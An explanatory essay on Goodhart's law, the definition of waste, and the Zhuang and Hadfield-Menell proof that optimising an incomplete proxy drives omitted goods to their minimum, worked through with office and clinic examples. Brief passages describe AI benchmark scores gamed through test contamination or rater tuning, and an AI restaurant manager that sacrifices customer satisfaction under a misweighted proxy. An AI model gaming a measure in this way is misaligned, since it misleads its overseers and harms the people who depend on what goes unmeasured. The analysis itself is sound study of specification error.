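# Goodhart's law and the definition of waste: how optimisation removes what was never measured

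## Goodhart's law and the gap between a measure and a goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to schools, police forces, companies and the training of AI systems. In a related problem, the measure stays reliable, but something it never covered disappears.

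Suppose an office director tells the staff to cut everything that does not serve customers. They keep the counter clerks and the telephone line, but cut the boiler inspection and the spare server because nobody can name a customer whom either has helped. For some months the office handles as many people as before, for less money. Then the main server fails and, without a spare, the office shuts for two weeks.

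The problem was the director's instruction, which the staff followed without falsifying any numbers. The director's *true objective* is everything the director cares about, written down or not, including both serving customers this month and having an office that can open next year. The staff instead optimised service to customers per pound spent. This was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that people optimise in place of the true objective. Maintenance was an *omitted good*, something that matters to the true objective but is missing from the proxy. The difference between the objective as written and the true objective is a *specification error*.

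The harm from such an error depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a person, organisation or computer program searches for options that score well on the proxy. A manager with one free afternoon might have cancelled only the magazine subscriptions, while a team with a month and a savings quota keeps going until it reaches the server. *Overoptimisation* is pushing a proxy past the point where further gains on it lower the true objective. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include the stage where more effort is merely useless, and sorts the causes into four variants.

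### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each claimed

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly began to use monetary targets. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so to control it the bank looks for an intermediate quantity that it might be able to manage. The stock of money seemed a good candidate. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had studied the relationship between money and movements in output and prices with A. D. Crockett in 1970, and their initial results suggested that it was quite stable, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described running it as troublesome and at times unhappy.

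In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls noticing a pattern across countries. There are several ways of counting money, and each country had chosen as its target the one whose relationship with the economy had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but the worst breakdowns came in the aggregates that governments had picked as targets. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Luck may account for a little of this pattern, since the relationship that looks best among several may look that way partly by chance.

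Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the papers came out in 1976. He proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart himself repeats this wording, but *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes the 1984 reprint as making the stronger prediction that the regularity "will collapse", without "tend to".

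His claim concerns a statistical relationship between two quantities, which can break down without any cheating or miscounting. The banks could have known the money stock exactly and still have lost its link to incomes. Economists often compare the law with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy alters the behaviour that produced the old statistics. Goodhart treats his law as containing the core of that argument and as somewhat more general, because the authorities have motives too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they met it, and they may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation by others to claim success.

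Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a wider claim, and arguably made it first. His 1976 paper was republished in a journal of evaluation research as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell called these "two laws". Later writers combined them into one, Campbell's law, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

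Campbell put his laws forward "at least for the U.S. scene", but he thought the problem might be universal, since writers on Soviet industry had described it too. He called his American evidence "predominantly anecdotal". One of his better examples compares Chicago's voting figures with its census. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures. Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Elections and censuses also differ in other ways, so one city cannot settle the matter. Still, the comparison suggests that the corruption came from how the figures were used rather than from weak safeguards.

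The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the spread of audits in British universities. Her example was examinations. The more everyone expects good results, the less the results help to tell candidates apart. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, which quotes her at length, includes her account of a 1792 proposal to give every answer a numerical mark. She argued that once examiners could measure performance, people could set targets for it, and a description of how students did became a standard for how they ought to do.

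These claims differ in strength and subject. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships. Campbell argued that heavier use of an indicator brings heavier corruption, both of the indicator and of the activity behind it. Strathern's sentence has no qualification, which helps to explain both its popularity and its weakness. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that people have interpreted the law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

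Even Goodhart's milder wording is false as a universal rule. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and this remained true after governments taught hand-washing in schools and required it of people who prepare food. Presumably the relationship held because washing removes germs whatever anyone's reason for doing it. The link between money and incomes, by contrast, depended on the habits of banks and their customers, which could change.

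### A corrupted measure and an omitted good

Goodhart's law is used to describe two failures that need different remedies. A *corrupted measure* has stopped tracking what it used to track. One of Campbell's examples is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a force solves. Citing Skolnick, he reports that officers under pressure to raise the rate failed to record some complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. As the rate improved, it became a less reliable measure of how many crimes the police had solved.

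The same failure now occurs in AI research. Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. A benchmark is useful only while its score tracks the ability it is meant to detect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways that connection weakens: developers train on public data that contain the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes. The score then reflects the tuning more than the ability.

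When an omitted good is lost, the measure stays accurate because it never covered that good. Campbell also gives an example of this, although he does not separate it from the others. An employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. An auditor could have confirmed every placement and found nothing wrong, because the count did not distinguish people who would have found work anyway from those who would not.

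Suppose the director's true objective is *V*, which rises with service to customers, *s*, and with the upkeep of the office, *u*. The director watches a number, *m*, that is meant to measure *s*. If the measure becomes corrupted, *m* rises but *s* does not. If upkeep is an omitted good, *m* tracks *s* accurately and both rise while *u* falls. Whether *V* ends higher or lower then depends on how much upkeep mattered and how much of it the staff removed, which the director cannot learn by making *m* more accurate.

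Some cases belong to both kinds. Campbell cites the literature on Soviet industry, where planners had several useful measures of a factory's productivity, including the total weight of its products and the number of items. A nail factory made the largest nails it could when weight became the official goal, and the smallest when the goal was the number of items. Nobody had to misreport anything. Weight had been a fair sign of useful production until it became the target, so the measure was corrupted. But the target had also left out a sensible mixture of sizes from the start.

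The distinction matters in practice because the usual defences, such as independent auditors, surprise inspections and fresh test questions, can expose a corrupted measure but don't help the director of the office, whose figures are correct. A clean audit may even make things worse by increasing confidence in an incomplete picture. Strathern's sentence describes the corrupted measure. Campbell's second law, about damage to the activity itself, comes closer to describing the omitted good, but most of his cases involve people distorting their work to improve a number. A good can also be lost when everyone involved is conscientious.

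An order to eliminate waste tends to fail in this second, less visible way. The savings are real and appear in the accounts at once. The accounts had no entry for what the spare server contributed to customer service, so removing it looks like pure gain. The loss appears in the figures only when the office closes, after months of good results have made the decision look sound.

### Why people use proxies anyway

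Few people can state their true objective in full, which the director would have had to do to avoid all this. A complete statement would have to mention the boiler, the server, the one clerk who remembers how the old filing system works, and many other things that nobody thinks about until they are gone. Writing such a list takes time, and the writer will still forget something.

Desired outcomes are also often hard to measure directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this as the ordinary reason for using a proxy. Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but too late to be useful. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe have long licensed some treatments on evidence about biomarkers, such as a laboratory reading that is supposed to predict recovery, because waiting to see how patients fare would delay the treatment for everyone. Central banks turned to the money stock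 for a similar reason, as something they might manage in the meantime.

Someone has to enforce the goal, so both sides need a result they can check. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. When this came out, they replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, a better score on that test. Most people thought this was a scandal, but a contract to improve "general competence" would have left the schools and the contractors arguing over whether anyone had earned the money.

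The American military introduced the "body count" in the Vietnam War to measure enemy casualties better. Campbell recounts that the early estimates were impossible to verify and unbelievably large, so the military adopted a deliberately cautious figure that counted only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. This was a better statistic, but commanders then began to judge battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a military goal alongside, or in place of, older ones such as control of territory.

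So people will keep using proxies, and many proxies do more good than harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in ordinary conditions does not establish that the course of action with the highest proxy score is also the best one for the target. It also does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes results worse.

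Two papers from 2025 put the possible outcomes into mathematical form, writing *G* for the goal, *M* for the proxy and *ξ* for the discrepancy between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* models optimisation by considering only cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. In the best case, *G* and *M* stay positively correlated and the goal rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case, the correlation disappears, so optimising the proxy further does nothing for the goal. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum while the proxy keeps rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* defines the strong case as starting slightly earlier, when the correlation turns negative and more optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

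The director's office could end up in any of these situations. If the budget had contained only idle subscriptions and duplicate forms, a crude instruction would have saved money and hurt no one. But it also contained a spare server, and the instruction gave the staff no way to distinguish it from waste. When does an incomplete objective do more harm than good?

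## What counts as waste, and who decides

What counts as waste depends partly on who gives the order to remove it. Under most definitions, someone lists the purposes that matter and calls any resource that doesn't serve them waste. The word has been used in a similar way for centuries. *A Brief History of the Concept of Waste in Production*, by Koskela, Sacks and Rooke, traces it to the Latin *vastum*. In Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, this meant land that was unusable or uncultivated and paid the king no tax, though villagers may well have grazed animals on some of it.

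### How auditors and manufacturers define waste

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) defines waste as spending government resources "carelessly, extravagantly, or without adequate purpose". GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, the rulebook for auditors of American public bodies, has almost the same definition but ends it with "to no purpose". A payment that achieves nothing is waste under both definitions. A programme that achieves a little at great expense has a purpose, but whether that purpose is adequate depends on how much the person judging it cares about the result. "Extravagantly" also requires a judgement. A first-class ticket gets an official to the meeting, so anyone who calls it waste has decided that the extra comfort was not worth the extra money.

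GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) states that "the determination of waste and abuse is subjective", so auditors do not have to perform specific procedures to detect either. If they come across waste, they may consider whether and how to report it. Even the standards' own examples, such as needlessly expensive travel, count as waste only "depending on the facts and circumstances". This is the latest revision, and it covers performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Anyone who orders the federal government to eliminate waste is therefore asking it to find something that its auditors have no duty to search for, because recognising waste takes judgement.

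Sometimes a broken rule replaces that judgement. In one of GAO's cases, an agency paid nearly $440,000 in salaries to ineligible employees before removing them. GAO counts the money as waste because officials had ignored the hiring laws. It would still do so even if some of those employees had done useful work, as they may have.

Manufacturers have a more mechanical definition. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, put it as an equation, which Buteau, in *Lessons from Taiichi Ohno*, gives as "Present capacity = Work + Waste." The Japanese original is harder to pin down, because it uses several overlapping words for work. Miller, in *The Toyota Production System by Taiichi Ohno, Chapter 2 Pt.1*, renders the last two terms as "work done" and "wasted effort". Either way, the equation rearranges to

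waste = present capacity − work

so the size of the waste depends on what the manager is willing to call work.

Ohno's interest in waste began with a subtraction of this sort. According to Koskela and colleagues, he wondered in 1945 how American workers could be nine times as efficient as Japanese ones, and concluded from the gap that the Japanese must be wasting something, before he had found the waste on the factory floor.

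He then gave people a more definite list of seven wastes to look for: overproduction, waiting, transportation, processing itself, inventory, motion and making defects. An engineer can watch for most of these in a workshop. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *7 Wastes* defines "inventory" as stock above the minimum that a tightly controlled system needs, and it includes inspection under defects. The director's staff could have used this list to justify cutting the boiler inspection and the spare server. Toyota itself, however, later made an exception to its low-stock rule for computer chips.

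Toyota's methods spread to other companies under the name "lean", whose central rule is that value means what the customer wants. *Taiichi Ohno*, an open textbook from UEN Pressbooks, defines waste as anything in a production system that does not directly add value to the customer. Taken literally, this definition counts clamping a part in place before drilling it as waste, since no customer pays for clamping. The Lean Enterprise Institute avoids this problem with a separate category, *incidental work*, for motions that operators must perform to make the product but that create no value from the customer's standpoint, such as reaching for a tool. It reserves "waste" for motions that create no value and can be eliminated, such as walking to fetch parts that could have been within reach. Under an older and harsher convention, the nineteenth-century Cambridge scholar William Whewell counted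 the effort spent on overcoming friction as waste, although no machine can run without it.

Incidental work is a useful but narrow category. Anyone who watches a driller for a minute can see why the part needs a clamp, but watching the counter clerks in an office would not show why its boiler needs inspecting. The category also covers only what the product itself requires. When a hospital trains doctors, much of the benefit goes to people those doctors will treat years later and elsewhere. Those people are not the hospital's customers today, and the training is not a step in treating its current patients.

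Ohno attached conditions to the removal of waste. O'Reilly's *The Property* quotes Ohno's view that the preliminary step is to identify wastes completely. Ohno also wanted managers to judge efficiency across the whole system rather than one worker or one line at a time. When an improvement freed people from their jobs, he held managers responsible for finding them other productive work instead of laying them off. An organisation that borrows the equation and adds a savings quota has dropped these conditions.

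### The strict sense and the residual sense

*Waste in the strict sense* is a use of resources that could stop without loss to anything anyone values. *Waste in the residual sense* is a use of resources that nobody has shown to serve a listed purpose. Unlike strict waste, residual waste depends on the list and the available evidence as well as on the activity itself. It can therefore shrink when somebody adds a purpose to the list or keeps better records, even if nobody works differently.

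GAO's definition does not match either sense neatly. The first-class ticket serves a listed purpose and the traveller values it, but an auditor may still call it waste because it costs too much for what it provides. That is a reasonable judgement about value for money. The problem is using the residual sense to find cuts and then describing the savings as if they had been waste in the strict sense.

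Suppose a team works 100 hours. Of these, 60 produce output the organisation measures, 30 produce value it does not measure, such as help for new colleagues, and 10 are idle. For simplicity, assume the idle hours would be no use even in an emergency. The team then has 10 hours of waste in the strict sense and 40 in the residual sense.

Suppose a team works 100 hours: 60 that each produce one unit of measured output, 30 of useful work that isn't measured, such as helping colleagues, and 10 idle. Its measured output per hour is 60/100, or 0.6. If the manager cuts the 10 idle hours, the figure rises to 60/90, or about 0.67. Cutting 10 hours of helping colleagues instead has the same effect, because the target counts only measured output. Cutting all 40 unmeasured hours raises the figure to 1.0 but reduces the hours of useful work from 90 to 60.

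A manager who removed 10 of the 40 hours at random would lose 7.5 useful hours on average. A quota of 20 would remove at least 10 useful hours however carefully the manager chose, because only 10 of the 40 are idle. Real managers don't cut at random, and many know who is idle. But the target gives them no reason to use that knowledge, and they may have reasons not to, if the idle person is a friend or the helpful person's work is hard to show in a report.

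The residual sense is still useful, because all 10 idle hours are among the 40 and an investigator can ignore the other 60. The 40 hours are a reasonable shortlist, provided that somebody then goes through them.

### Efficiency scores and missing outputs

Formal measures of efficiency have the same structure. Efficiency is a ratio of weighted outputs to weighted inputs:

efficiency = (*u*₁*y*₁ + *u*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …)

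Here each *y* is the amount of an output, such as patients treated, each *x* is the amount of an input, such as staff, and the *u*s and *v*s are weights for how much each one counts. Leaving an output out of the formula is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Choosing the weights is awkward, because few people would want to say how many treated patients one trained doctor is worth. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced *data envelopment analysis* (DEA), which does not require the analyst to choose the weights. For each hospital, a computer finds the weights that give it the highest possible score, provided that no hospital in the sample would score above 1 with the same weights. Hospitals that reach 1 form the *frontier*, the best performance observed, and the others are scored by how close they come to it.

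Two hypothetical hospitals have 100 staff each. The first treats 1,000 patients and trains nobody. The second treats 800 patients and trains 40 doctors. If patients treated are the only output counted, the second hospital scores 800/1,000, or 0.8, and a consultant might conclude that it could treat a quarter more patients with the same staff. Once training also counts as an output, its score rises to 1.0. This result depends on weighting each trained doctor as at least five patients, because the 40 doctors must make up for the 200 fewer patients treated.

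A score of 1.0 does not prove that the second hospital wastes nothing. It is the only one of the two that trains anyone, so the method has nothing to compare its training with and would have given it 1.0 even for a single trainee. Adding an output to the basic model can never lower a hospital's score, because the computer can give the new output a weight of zero. Leaving out an output makes useful work look like waste, but an analyst who adds enough outputs can make almost every hospital look efficient, including those that waste resources.

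Both problems bear on *Does integration of HIV and sexual and reproductive health services* (Obure, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016), which examined 40 health facilities in Kenya and Swaziland using data from 2008–09 and 2010–11. The inputs were staff and floor space, and the outputs were patients seen for services such as family planning and HIV testing. With these inputs and outputs, the mean score was 0.45. The researchers also had a measure of the quality of care, which covered the condition of the facility, the technical standard of the work and how staff treated patients. When they added quality as an output, the mean rose to 0.65, but other ways of including it gave means as low as 0.22.

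The same clinics appeared to be wasting between about a third and more than three-quarters of their potential, depending on how the model treated quality. Obure and colleagues warn that too many variables in a small sample can inflate the scores, so some of the rise from 0.45 to 0.65 may be an artefact. They also plotted quality against efficiency, and the results suggested that a clinic could be efficient without sacrificing quality, so a clinic can't explain a poor score just by saying that it gave better care.

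Teaching hospitals are the standard example of a comparison that leaves out an output. Grosskopf and colleagues compared the patient services of 236 American teaching hospitals with those of 556 non-teaching ones. *A mixed-integer slacks-based measure data envelopment analysis* reports that only about 10 per cent of the teaching hospitals could compete, and argues that such comparisons need to count teaching and research. *Cost efficiency of university hospitals in the Nordic countries* (2010) explains that university hospitals look like outliers because, according to earlier research, teaching and research interfere with the routines of patient care and raise its cost.

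In a later study of 254 teaching hospitals, Grosskopf and colleagues found that those facing stronger competition tended to be more efficient, apparently without any loss of teaching, so some of the apparent waste in those hospitals was probably real.

A systematic review by Batbaatar, Batsukh and colleagues, *Input–Output Specification in Hospital Data Envelopment Analysis*, found that hospital scores are highly sensitive to which inputs and outputs analysts choose. *Evaluating Hospital Efficiency and Productivity*, a study of 13 Greek public hospitals, counted the volume of services without adjusting for quality or for how complicated the cases were. The researchers acknowledge that hospitals with harder cases may look less efficient as a result. They also acknowledge that they cannot estimate the size of this bias from their data, so they have no way to correct for it.

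### Who writes the list, and who has to prove the case

According to a post from the Lean Enterprise Institute, waste is "in the eye of the beholder" to many people, and tools for finding it won't help much without an understanding of the organisation's purpose. A company's owners can more or less settle its purpose, but people disagree about a government's purpose, and elections change who decides it.

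In 2025 the Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending. NPR's *Government accountability official says fraud does exist, but it's not widespread* reported that the administration had not shown clear evidence of fraud. DOGE and the White House press secretary had pointed instead to cancelled contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion, and to other spending that did not fit the administration's political priorities. A new government may stop paying for purposes that it rejects. But rejecting a programme's purpose is different from discovering that the money served no purpose, and the people who valued the programme lose something. The power to decide which purposes count belongs to whoever writes the budget, the efficiency model or the prompt asking an AI system which Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel.

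Even people who agree on the list will find items whose use nobody can explain, and someone then has to bear the burden of proof. The English writer G. K. Chesterton put it on the person who wants to cut. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first has found out what the fence was for. The rule, now known as *Chesterton's fence*, still lets people remove the fence once they know why it was built, if they decide that the reason no longer applies.

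The case for the rule is that failing to see a use for something is weak evidence that it has none, especially if the use arises only in unusual conditions. The main server had not yet failed, so the director's staff could not name a customer the spare server had helped. People who have run a system for years also tend to know more about it than an outsider with a savings target.

But they also have a stake in keeping it, and a determined manager can find a purpose for almost anything. The original reason may be lost, or there may never have been a good one. Wasted effort can also be as hard to see as an omitted good. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, complained in 1911 that awkward or ill-directed movements troubled people less than wasted materials did, because the movements "leave nothing visible or tangible behind them". He thought the wasted effort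 was the greater loss. If every unexplained activity stays until someone has researched its history, much wasted effort will continue, and the money spent on it will not be available for anything else.

Government Executive (2025) credits past work on GAO's high-risk list, which covers the federal programmes most prone to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, with savings of $759 billion, including $84 billion in the latest two years. GAO's *High-Risk Series* puts federal spending at about $6.8 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. The recent savings average about $42 billion a year, a large sum but only about 0.6 per cent of that spending. The total does not show whether any of those savings caused losses that nobody recorded.

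Some waste is also obvious enough to meet Chesterton's test quickly. GAO describes an agency that spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and unused licences because it did not know what it had already bought or how often anyone used it. Everyone knows what a software licence is for, so once the agency has a record showing that nobody uses a particular one, there is little room to dispute that it is waste.

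The amount of proof required before a cut should therefore depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a spare server costs £2,000 a year, the main server has a one-in-twenty chance of failing in any year, and a two-week closure would cost £100,000. Without the spare, the expected loss is £5,000 a year, so cutting it is a mistake, even though it will look like a saving in nineteen years out of twenty. Cancelling a £200-a-year magazine subscription needs less proof, because the office can renew it next month if somebody complains, and an inquiry into why the office first took the magazine would probably cost more than the subscription.

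## Why a good left out of the objective is driven to its minimum

The staff needed savings, and they cut the spare server in the director's office because it used money without adding to the one figure they had to raise. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the same pattern in computer systems that optimise a function of many variables when the objective depends on only some of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

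Russell gave no proof of his remark, and "often" leaves open when it holds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) later proved a version of it in a model. The model describes a human who sets a goal for a robot, but the mathematics would be the same for a manager given a target.

### The model and its first theorem

The model represents the world as a list of *L* numbers, called attributes. Each measures something people value, so the true objective, *U*, rises whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same.

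Resources are limited, so only states in which a cost function, *C*, is at most zero are feasible. *C* rises with every attribute, and once resources are used up, increasing one good requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The proxy depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and increases with each of them. The other attributes are the omitted goods. The optimiser changes the world gradually, staying within the available resources, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path it takes to get there.

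By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted good is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose it has settled at a state *s*\*, but some omitted good *k* is still above its floor.

1. Lower *k* by a small amount, *ε*. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't mention *k*.
2. The cost falls, because every good uses resources, so there is now something to spare.
3. Spend it on a small increase, *δ*, in some good *j* that the proxy does mention. If *δ* is small enough, the new state is still affordable.
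4. The proxy is now higher than it was at *s*\*, so *s*\* was not the best state for the proxy after all.

This contradicts the assumption that the process had finished, so no omitted good can still be above its floor.

These steps never use the true objective, so an omitted good falls to its minimum even if people value it more than everything on the list. An order to eliminate waste in the residual sense has the same effect.

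Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". Driving a good to its minimum is a loss only if people would have been better off keeping more of it, and the theorem does not show whether they would have been.

### A clinic with four services

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy.

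Suppose a clinic provides consultations, vaccinations, home visits and support for people who care for a sick relative, and its true value is the sum of the levels of these four services. The health authority measures only consultations and vaccinations, so the proxy is the sum of those two levels.

Running a service at a given level uses capacity equal to the square of that level, and the clinic has 100 units of capacity. Raising a service from 1 to 2 therefore takes 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15. Squaring the level is a simple way to model decreasing returns. For example, the first home visits go to patients nearby, and later ones require a long drive.

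The clinic starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with few consultations and vaccinations and a lot of home visiting and support for carers. The squares of these numbers add up to 100, so the clinic is already at full capacity. The manager then moves capacity steadily from the two unmeasured services to the two measured ones.

| Each measured service | Each unmeasured service | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
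| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target does good, because the clinic was neglecting consultations. At the starting point, an extra unit of a measured service takes away only about a seventh of a unit of an unmeasured one. True value rises from 16 to 20, the highest this clinic can reach, at (5, 5, 5, 5), where the exchange is one for one. After that, each extra unit of a measured service takes away more than one unit of an unmeasured one, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) true value has fallen back to 16.

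The last step has the worst trade-off. The proxy rises by 0.14 while the two unmeasured services lose their last 2 units, so the clinic gives up about 14 units of unmeasured service for each unit the proxy gains. The manager cannot see this from the proxy, which rises in every row.

Choosing two different services to measure would not help. Whichever two of the four the target covers, those two end at 7.07 and the others at zero, for a true value of 14.1. Measuring more services does help. The final true value is 10 with one service measured, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. With three measured, the clinic ends with a higher true value than it started with, even though it has closed the fourth service.

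A health authority comparing several clinics might never suspect that consultations and home visits compete for capacity. Suppose a clinic with 100 units of capacity runs every service at level 5, and a larger one with 400 units runs every service at level 10. The clinic with more consultations also has more home visits, but within either clinic, once there is no spare capacity, more consultations mean fewer home visits. The correlation comes from the difference in capacity, and setting a target does not increase any clinic's capacity. Neth (2026) re-examines the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* and makes the general point that Theorem 1 can explain why such correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

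### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the clinic example is bounded because a clinic cannot make fewer than zero home visits. The clinic's true value never falls below 14.1 on this path, about 1.9 less than its starting value. Theorem 2 covers the case where the loss has no limit.

The condition is that no change in one direction can continue forever without making the state infeasible or unacceptable. Formally, for every level of true value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true for any level of true value, however low, any incomplete proxy of the kind in the model, and any good it omits. If the minimum for that good is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to the chosen level or below it.

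The main idea of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least *u*, some state has the highest proxy score. If the floor leaves enough room, the optimiser can start from that state, lower the omitted good slightly further, and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. This raises the proxy score above that of any feasible state worth at least *u*, so an optimiser that keeps going must end up in a state worth less than *u*.

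The floor matters because it limits how far the optimiser can take this trade. The clinic example cannot show the effect of a deeper floor because it squares each level. A level of −3 would use as much capacity as a level of 3, but the model requires a lower level always to use less. Neth's example allows negative levels. Its two goods are happiness, *x*, which the proxy measures, and beauty, *y*, which it omits. True value is *x* + *y*, and a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the optimiser ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a true value of about 4.25.

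Lowering the floor to −10 raises happiness only to about 4.32, and the total falls to −5.7. With a floor of −100, happiness is still about 4.32 and the total is about −95.7. Almost all the resources were already going to happiness, so driving beauty down further frees very little. The optimiser still does it because the proxy measures the tiny gain in happiness but not the huge loss of beauty.

How low a good's floor is depends on what neglect does to it. A closed library provides no books, and the harm usually stops there. But a public body that has lost people's trust may face active hostility, which is worse than having no relationship with them. The theorem is more worrying for goods like trust. Even then, "arbitrarily bad" refers to a comparison across worlds with lower and lower floors. In Neth's example, the loss is finite for any given floor.

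Decreasing returns are what make the trades go bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra true value it provides per unit of extra cost:

sensitivity of good *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the clinic, the sensitivity to each service is 1 divided by twice the service's level. At the start it is 0.5 for consultations and about 0.07 for home visits, so moving capacity to consultations makes sense. When all four services are at level 5, the sensitivity to each is 0.1. Beyond that point it is lower for the measured services than for the unmeasured ones, but the manager keeps expanding the measured services.

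Their Proposition 1 guarantees compactness under three conditions. First, each good's sensitivity never rises as the good increases, and it approaches zero. Second, each good's value and cost don't depend on the levels of the others, so total value and total cost are sums over the goods. Third, the extra cost of another unit never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Without decreasing returns, the clinic would lose no total value. Suppose each level of service used the same amount of capacity, and the four levels could add up to at most 16. Moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (8, 8, 0, 0) would then leave the true value at 16. Theorem 1 would still hold, with both unmeasured services at zero. The true objective in this example counts only the total, so it would not reflect any harm to patients who relied on home visits.

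### Criticisms and an extension

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong test, for two reasons. The first is that it can hold when optimisation does no harm. In the example of happiness and beauty, someone who starts at (2, 2) goes from a total of 4 to 4.25, so optimising the incomplete proxy is better than doing nothing. Compactness also holds for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and ends up worse off.

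The compactness condition can also fail when the harm is real, because it rules out any true objective with a lower limit on how bad things can get. Compressing true value to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states people prefer, gives it such a limit. The optimiser still reaches the same state, with no beauty, and people would still regret it.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one omitted good above its floor. By Theorem 1, fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are today.

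This gives an argument for caution about things that already work tolerably well, which Neth connects with Chesterton's fence. A world that is far from ideal may still contain an unmeasured good that no gain elsewhere could replace. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but it is a demanding condition, and harm can occur without it. The clinic does not meet it at (1, 1, 7, 7), because closing only the home visits and sharing the capacity equally among the other three services would give 17.3, more than 16. The clinic still ends up worse off because its target removes both unmeasured services.

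The starting point also matters if there is strict waste to remove. A badly run clinic at (3, 3, 3, 3) uses only 36 of its 100 units of capacity and has a true value of 12. It can raise both measured services to 6.4 without cutting the other two, which increases its value to 18.8. If the manager then closes both unmeasured services, the value falls to 14.1, which is still higher than at the start. An observer who compared only the first and last years would call the target a success, although the clinic had lost most of the available gain.

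Even a target that includes every good can give them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off differently than people do. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Under some proxies that reward both, the system scores highest by serving as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

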